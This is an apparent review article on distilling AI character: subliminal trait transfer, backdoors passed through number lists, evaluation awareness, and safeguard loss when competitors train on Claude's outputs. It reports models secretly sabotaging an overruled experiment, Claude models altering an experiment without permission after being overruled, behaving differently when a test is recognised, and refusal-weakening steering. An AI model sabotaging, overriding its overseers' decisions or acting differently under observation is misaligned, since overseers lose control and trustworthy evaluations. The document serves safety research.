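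Early versions that had read the documents could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team also tried training on pairs of good and bad replies with a variant of DPO, but the gains over SFT were small and inconsistent and the training was harder to keep stable, so they recommend SFT. Training on another model's outputs also risked teaching the student patterns nobody intended. For example, a set of examples in which the model sensibly asked for clarification taught the student to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

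*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) passed characters between models from different developers. The 11 characters included a loving assistant, a sarcastic one and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful advice, each described in about ten sentences. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and three small students from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families answered the same prompts in their usual way. DPO trained each student to prefer the teacher's replies to its own. SFT then trained each student on 12,000 texts it had written, in which it described its character or talked with a copy of itself. No human compared any replies, but because the method used DPO, it wasn't copying alone.

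To measure character without asking about it, the researchers told a student to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the reply showed. Repeating this over about 150 traits produced a ranking of the traits for each model. The average correlation between the three students' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training as the loving persona, so models with different origins had converged on much the same character. When told to drop any role-play, students trained this way also stayed in character more often than students that had only been prompted.

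The method also worked for the saboteur persona, so it does not favour good characters over bad ones. It is also unclear how much of what the students learned was values. When asked where to buy steroids, five of the personas declined, each in a different voice. Maiya and colleagues say that the training changes manner more than content. The model that judged the rankings was also the teacher, so it may have recognised its own way of expressing a trait.

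### What a test can show when the model may recognise it

Asking a model about its values is the weakest of these tests. After training on the 2% of conflicting examples, Baines and colleagues' model still recited the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before, but it followed the charter 13% of the time.

Observing what a model does is better, but a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Let $q$ be the share of test runs in which it does. The measured rate of misconduct is then

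$$m=q\,m_{\text{recognised}}+(1-q)\,m_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a policy institute, reports that in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. If a model with $q=0.8$ behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, a measured failure rate of 1% would mean a failure rate of 5% when it didn't recognise one. A thousand test runs without a failure would normally suggest a true failure rate below about 0.3%. For this model, only about 200 of those runs would be informative, so the limit would rise to 1.5%. Reading the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested would catch few of the other 800.

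That is the worst case, since a model that recognises a test may not behave any better. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a fictional AI laboratory as agents who had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that suspecting a test made the model behave better.

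The same scenario tests how far Anthropic's newer training carries over. The company has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the older tests. In the new scenario, Opus 4.5 stopped or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The model told the team each time. These models stayed honest but did not reliably accept a decision they disagreed with, although Anthropic had tried to teach them to defer to people. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produce failures, and had refined this one partly on Opus 4.5, so the figures don't measure how often such failures happen in normal use.

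A more informative kind of test makes good conduct costly and varies the cost. Baines and colleagues raised the price of the crew that the charter required. The model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew as the price rose, while the model trained with the 2% of conflicting examples gave up the charter more readily. Such a test distinguishes a firm disposition from a weak one even when both models describe their values in the same words. It can't show how a model would act with real money or people at stake, because a model that recognises a test may not treat the cost as real.

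## Traits that pass without appearing in the data

A careful reader of WildChat could have predicted that a Llama model would pick up neutral opinions from it, because most of the relevant replies were neutral. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model trained only on lists of numbers took on the favourite animal of the model that had written them, which no reader could have predicted from the numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026.

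### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) set out the standard procedure in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*:

1. A system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might add 654, 823, 571 and so on.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
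4. The student, a fresh copy of the model behind the teacher, goes through ordinary SFT on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one run by Feng and colleagues, the teacher was prompted to love cats, and the student named cats 87% of the time after training on 25,800 number lists. Researchers usually also train a control student on lists from a teacher without such a prompt. If the control student doesn't acquire the preference, training on number lists in general can't be the cause.

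In the original study, students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*.

Different features of the data seem to carry the trait in different models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across its replies, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order, the effect on GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo drew new lists at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. These lists had 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

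### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same parameters as their teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026) give a short version of the derivation in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let $\Delta$ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ record how much each output on the training data changes with each parameter. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step to close that gap moves the student by

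$$\delta\;\propto\;J^{\top}J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta\;\propto\;\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. The product is zero only if the outputs on those data don't depend on what changed in the teacher.

Suppose a teacher model has two parameters, and learning to love owls raised the first by 3 and the second by 1. On some number prompt, the score for "654" rises by 0.1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 0.5 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's score is 0.8 higher than the student's. Training closes the gap by raising the student's parameters in proportion to 0.1 and 0.5, so both go up, as the teacher's did. In a student with a different starting point, each unit of the first parameter might lower that score by 0.3. Training would then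 close the same gap by pushing the first parameter down, and overall the student would move away from the teacher's change.

The theorem covers one small step. It doesn't determine how much of a particular trait transfers, because $\Delta$ contains everything that changed in the teacher. Over many steps, $J$ also changes. Zhang and Chen found that transfer in small networks weakened when the teacher had moved far from the shared starting point.

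*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens over a full training run. The teacher and student were small networks with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three with no meaning, and both started from the same random initial weights. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, but it could then classify 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of the student's training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed that component from each step, the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

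### How robust the effect is

In language models, the trait may pass from teacher to student as a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that training on numbers the teacher generates gives the student a similar one. Cancelling the vector in the teacher, with the prompt still in place, removed nearly all of the effect. For four of the 16 animals tested, including frogs and giraffes, the vector didn't change the model's stated preference, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

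Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. They found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

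Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest-rank additions transferred the preference best. Training all the parameters also worked when they used 500,000 lists. However, they tested their students under the system prompt used in training, so Nief and colleagues' point about prompts still applies.

The disagreement matters in practice because someone who inspected only the data could not have predicted which student would acquire the preference. The student that named cats 87% of the time had the smallest possible LoRA addition. Another student, trained on the same 25,800 lists but with all its parameters free to change, named them 3% of the time. Penalties that keep a student close to its original parameters, a common precaution against side effects, also strengthened the transfer.

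### Skills and hidden triggers

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried traits that are harder to produce, again with teachers and students built on the same model:

| Trait | Student's training data | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27% | 60% | 95% |
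| Trying to cheat at computer chess | Number lists | 11% | 58% | 100% |

A control student trained on the untrained model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 27% on letter counting. Students trained on numbers from teachers with random steering vectors cheated at chess in at most 7% of games, so the effect depends on what the steering does.

They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. This kind of hidden trigger is called a backdoor, and a tester who didn't know about the names could easily miss it.

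Hidden transfer through text alone has limits. When the trait was predicting the outputs of a small random network, a student trained on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values. It learned part of the task only when it was trained to match the teacher's token probabilities. In every experiment, the student scored well below its teacher.

Dubiński and colleagues also list sycophancy among the traits that other researchers have passed on this way. So a developer who deletes a teacher's sycophantic replies from the training data may still get a sycophantic student.

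### A weakened teacher and its harmless replies

For safety, the most relevant hidden trait is a willingness to help with harmful requests. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how it passes in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, a study from June 2026. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely governs whether it refuses. To find that direction, the team subtracted the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They then weakened the teacher's refusals by adding a negative multiple $\alpha$ of the direction $v$ to its activations $h$:

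$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v,\qquad \alpha<0$$

The weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student built on the same model trained on the replies. A control student trained on the normal teacher's replies to the same prompts. These are the shares of 100 harmful requests that each model went along with, as judged by GPT-4.1:

| $\alpha$ | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
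|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The team summarises each row with a transfer ratio, the student's rise above its control divided by the teacher's:

$$\tau(\alpha)=\frac{S_\alpha-S_0}{T_\alpha-T_0}$$

At the strongest setting, the ratio was 0.32 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had almost stopped refusing, while the Qwen student got steadily worse.

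Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training sets a firmer boundary, but they haven't tested this. The same $\alpha$ may not have the same strength in both models, because the team did not scale the two directions to equal length. But even when both teachers complied with roughly half of the requests, the Llama student complied with 5% and the Qwen student with 25%.

The control students show that fine-tuning on just any harmless replies would not have done this much damage. However, the study didn't include a comparison with a random direction, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in any way. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled. A teacher that can't refuse may also include fewer warnings in its harmless replies, and that difference would be visible in the text. The study therefore shows that harmless-looking replies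 can weaken a student's refusals, but it is less clear that the cause is invisible in the text.

### When the teacher only scores the student's text

Askin and colleagues, who first posted their study in May 2026, asked whether misalignment would still pass if the teacher wrote nothing. They made teachers by training aligned models on bad replies of one kind, such as medical advice, which tends to make a model misaligned on other subjects too. Students built on the same aligned models then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts about 29 other topics. The team compared all three forms of distillation. For SFT and for matching the teacher's full probabilities, another model removed any of the teacher's replies that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment. These are the shares of test replies that were coherent but misaligned:

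| Model | Teacher | SFT | Full probabilities | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT did in all three models, even though the students trained on no text written by the teacher. Filtering the students' replies before each update removed 15% to 20% of them but hardly changed the results, which suggests that the misalignment did not come mainly from the teacher reinforcing occasional bad replies.

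"Subliminal" is a loose description of these experiments. Many of the prompts asked for advice, so the student could learn fairly directly from the teacher's scores which words a bad adviser would prefer. In the SFT runs, slightly bad advice could also have passed the filter. A version with mathematics problems is closer to the number experiment, and its effect was much smaller. A Llama student gave misaligned replies 67% of the time after on-policy training on everyday prompts, but 25% of the time after training on over six times as many mathematics examples. The original model's rate was 7%. In another run, the text consisted of the dataset's own correct solutions and the teacher supplied only its probabilities, yet the student still gave misaligned replies 22% of the time.

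The team could also pair one teacher with text from another. One Qwen teacher had learned to be a bad medical tutor, and another to write bad summaries about sport. These are the shares of misaligned replies when the students acted as medical tutors:

| Teacher supplying the probabilities | Text by the bad tutor | Text by the bad summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical tutor | 65% | 62% |
| Bad sports summariser | 5% | 9% |

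The results changed little with the text but a lot with the teacher. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and the data determine how much of it passes to the student, as the mathematics results suggest. This conclusion applies to methods that use the teacher's probabilities. In SFT, the text is the student's only source of information about the teacher, so nobody can vary the text and the teacher separately.

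Training data that look clean therefore don't guarantee that a student model is free of its teacher's unwanted traits. Experiments have shown this for preferences, weakened refusals and some kinds of bad advice. The claim that it also holds for scheming or a secret loyalty is an inference. Dubiński and colleagues chose skills, backdoors and chess partly as stand-ins for such traits, because the traits themselves are hard to produce and measure.

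### Transfer between unrelated models

The warning applies to fewer cases if traits can pass only between related models. Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must share a starting point, because odd patterns in the numbers can give a student the trait only if its network links the patterns to the trait in the same way as the teacher's. Blank and colleagues' results support this view, since steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with that trait.

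Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted how many gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
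| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

The numbers in the lower rows are too high to be due to chance, but the typical effect is tiny. A few students gained far more, up to 61 points in the second row. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general ability to write.

Traits pass between different models more easily through the teacher's probabilities than through its text alone. With on-policy distillation, a fondness for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between two generations of Qwen. But a teacher that loves bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions one, and the student learns from that probability. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, almost no preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger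 one.

Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as admiration for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions, and filters removed every answer in which they detected a hint of it. Student models from other families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which people and language models could often spot. The preference therefore passed more because the filters missed these traces than because the answers contained a hidden code.

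In another method, the teacher helps select training data instead of writing it. Researchers take an existing set of preference data and keep the pairs in which a prompt such as "You really love owls" most increases the teacher's leaning towards the preferred reply. A student trained on those pairs with DPO starts to favour owls, and this too can work when the teacher and student come from different model families. So a model used only to select training data may pass traits to the student. Developers often use models to filter data, though in these experiments the researchers chose the pairs specifically to transmit the trait.

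### What a good teacher might pass on

The theorem applies to good traits as well as bad ones. Suppose a teacher and student started with the same parameters, and the teacher became aligned through a change to its own. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any subject can't, to first order, move the student in the opposite direction to that change, and may partly reproduce it.

Askin and colleagues tested this by giving misaligned students an aligned teacher. All three forms of distillation reduced misalignment to nearly the level of the original models, whichever kind of bad reply had caused it. The aligned teacher's everyday advice was visibly good, so this result alone isn't evidence of hidden transfer. But the aligned teacher also reduced misalignment with other data, by varying amounts. This happened even when the text was the same bad replies that had misaligned the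 student, because the student was learning from the teacher's probabilities for that text.

Alignment transferred more completely than misalignment, which teachers passed on only in part. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because the students had gone through extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them. If so, the aligned teacher was restoring alignment the students had recently had, which is easier than creating it.

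The most important case for replacing RLHF is an unaligned base model learning from a teacher that started as the same base model and then went through RLHF. The theorem and the repair experiments suggest that such a student could acquire more of the teacher's alignment than is visible in the teacher's replies. They don't show how much more, or whether the student would acquire stable values as well as the ability to reply well to requests for advice. The student would also acquire the teacher's faults in the same way. The number experiments suggest that a student from an unrelated base model would learn much less beyond what the text and any shared probabilities contain.

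## Models trained on competitors' outputs

Some companies train models on the replies of a competitor's model. They usually start from their own base model, so the new model should learn little beyond what the text contains. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, and says the resulting models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Even if alignment can be copied, those safeguards could be lost for other reasons.

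### The accusation and the dispute

Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, aimed at coding and using software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for 3.4 million aimed at similar skills, and DeepSeek for about 150,000, mostly on reasoning. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model, by having it grade replies against rubrics, and had it answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors.

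Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) made a firmer claim, that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer", and gave larger numbers, attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic had also found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. On this account, a distilled model gains dangerous skills from harmless examples without gaining Claude's restraint. However, Anthropic gave no refusal rates for a distilled model, and it has a commercial interest in the question.

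The US government made the same complaint that month against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), in the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026). The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but called these companies' use of it malicious and the core of their strategy. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique at talks in July, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese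 developers called it one factor among several. In the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quoted a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance.

### How a copy can lose safeguards

One reason is that coding prompts rarely draw a refusal, so the exchanges give a student model few refusals to copy. Suppose that Claude refuses one such prompt in 10,000. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain about 15 refusals. MiniMax's 13 million would contain about 1,300, more than the thousand examples in STAR-1, which were enough to train small models to refuse most harmful requests. But MiniMax's refusals would be scattered among millions of helpful replies, and most would concern odd coding requests.

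Moonshot and DeepSeek may have collected a wider range of Claude's responses. Anthropic found that both had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models', and saved exchanges for training. Customers sometimes ask for harmful things, so their requests probably led to more refusals than prompts written to extract coding skill would.

The developer may also delete the refusals, either deliberately, to make the model more compliant, or unintentionally. For example, a quality filter that keeps only transcripts in which the code runs or the answer is correct will remove every refusal.

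Some safeguards operate outside the model, so a student trained on its replies can't learn them. Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies and can block them. Anthropic also bans accounts and asks some users to prove their identity. If a model complies with 5% of disguised harmful requests and its classifiers stop nine out of ten of those replies, the public service gives a harmful reply to 0.5% of such requests. A student that copied the model perfectly but ran without the classifiers would do so 5% of the time, ten times as often.

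One set of government tests suggests that these outer layers matter a great deal. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran several US models with their classifiers switched off but their safety training intact (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. Their safety training evidently did not keep them from doing this work, so a faithful copy of either model would have done it too.

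Classifiers can also limit what a student model learns, because a blocked request leaves no answer to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its classifiers, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that it thought had weaker safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such gaps in the training data may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is comparatively weak at cyberattacks. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that dangerous skills carry over from harmless exchanges. Both could be partly right if general reasoning carries over more easily than specialised attack skills.

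### What testers have found

The largest published gap concerns DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports tests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using the developers' services, so the results exclude any filters on DeepSeek's own service. CAISI can't have run GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 this way, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their weights, so filters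 may account for some of the gap. They may not explain all of it, because the US group also included OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public.

The next generation reliably refused direct harmful requests but was no harder to attack. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but their attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One of these attacks had circulated publicly for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged on V4 Pro. They did not test a US model alongside it, so the results don't show how its safeguards compare with those of US models. CAISI (2026) also evaluated V4 Pro, but reported only its capability and cost.

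Two evaluations from July 2026 cover models that the US agencies linked to distillation. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, but refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did, but less often than other Chinese models. Public attacks never hijacked it as an agent. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its bare weights but left the US models' classifiers on for these safeguard tests.

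Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 are the closest thing to a known student and teacher pair, because US agencies reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, and those models attempted the attack too. K3's willingness is therefore weak evidence that training on Claude's outputs failed to copy its refusals, because Claude may not refuse such tasks either without its outer safeguards.

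### The openly released students of R1

Results from DeepSeek's R1-distilled models are easier to interpret because the models' teacher is known. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small and medium-sized Qwen and Llama models that it had trained by SFT on about 800,000 examples. Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, gave the 70-billion-parameter version 1,260 test prompts and classed 12% of its replies as unsafe, against 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. This comparison doesn't show how distillation affected safety, because o3-mini is neither the student's teacher nor the model it started from.

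Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, came closer to a useful comparison. Working at the telecoms company China Unicom, they tested all six students and the instruction-tuned versions of the same Qwen and Llama models. These are the results on Chinese questions that a model should decline to answer:

| Model | Refused, instruction-tuned | Refused, distilled | Harmful, instruction-tuned | Harmful, distilled |
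|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59% | 59% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64% | 60% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 61% | 59% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 64% | 59% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 64% | 63% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52% | 55% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The distilled models refused about as often as before, and four of the six gave fewer harmful replies. But four of the six became 3.5 to 9.8 percentage points less accurate at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions, and all six got worse at recognising discrimination. The four Qwen models also included responsible guidance in their refusals less often.

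Zhang and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned versions as the students' starting points, but DeepSeek's release lists plain pretrained models for all but the 70-billion-parameter student. For the other five, the table therefore compares two ways of post-training the same pretrained model. The students trained with SFT on DeepSeek's data refused nearly as often as the versions Alibaba and Meta post-trained. This is modest evidence that a student can learn to refuse from its teacher's outputs, though recent pretrained models may have learned some refusals from chatbot text on the web.

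These tests used plain questions, and R1 itself is weak under attack. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania, in which attacks on R1 succeeded with all 50 harmful prompts. A model trained on R1's outputs that produces harmful answers under attack may therefore have copied R1 accurately.

Its refusals may also be fragile because of distillation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some prompts, the first sentence of the 8-billion-parameter Llama student's written reasoning determined whether it refused. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. The pattern also appeared in a Qwen student of the same teacher, whereas in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision formed gradually. The paper suggests that imitating reasoning may give a student "the form of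 deliberation without its full function". But the pattern could also come from R1, and running the same test on R1 would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Failed transfer or the developer's choice

A weak safety score can mean that alignment did not carry over, or that the developer never tried to copy it. These developers do appear to train their models to behave in the ways they care about. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% for its answers in English. Kimi is unlikely to have learned that pattern from an American model. GLM-5.2's better results on biology and hijacking suggest that developers who all train on competitors' outputs can end up with quite different safeguards.

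Adding refusals also takes fairly little training. Zhang and colleagues trained R1 and the six models distilled from it on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety with written reasoning. Refusals rose by about 18 percentage points on average, and reasoning ability did not fall noticeably. DeepSeek could presumably have done something similar before release.

To separate the causes, a tester needs the rate of harmful replies, $h$, from four systems under the same attacks. The first is the teacher as a public service, with its classifiers. The second is the same teacher without them. The third is a student that starts from the competitor's pretrained model and trains on the teacher's replies to a representative set of prompts, harmful ones included, with every refusal kept. The fourth is the model that the competitor released. The gap that outsiders see then splits into three parts:

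$$h_{\text{released}}-h_{\text{service}}=\underbrace{(h_{\text{teacher}}-h_{\text{service}})}_{\text{outside safeguards}}+\underbrace{(h_{\text{student}}-h_{\text{teacher}})}_{\text{failed transfer}}+\underbrace{(h_{\text{released}}-h_{\text{student}})}_{\text{developer's choices}}$$

Suppose the four rates were 2% for the service, 10% for the bare teacher, 25% for the full student and 90% for the released model. Of the 88-point gap between the service and the released model, 8 points would come from the missing classifiers, 15 from failed transfer and 65 from the competitor's choices about what to copy, what to delete and what further training to do. Those 65 points would include unintended effects, since training on harmless coding examples can make a model refuse less often. Training another student on the same data plus the coding transcripts would measure that effect. Training a student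 on none of the teacher's replies would measure how often the pretrained model refuses without them.

Public evaluations mostly measure only the total gap. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 both on Moonshot's own service, with a filter, and from the released weights, without one. This is the right kind of comparison for measuring the filter's share of that gap, but reasoning was on in the service and off in the released-weights version, so either change could explain a difference between them. Anthropic is well placed to run the whole experiment because it can test Claude with and without classifiers and already does research on distilling its own models. Several Chinese developers publish pretrained models that could serve as the student.
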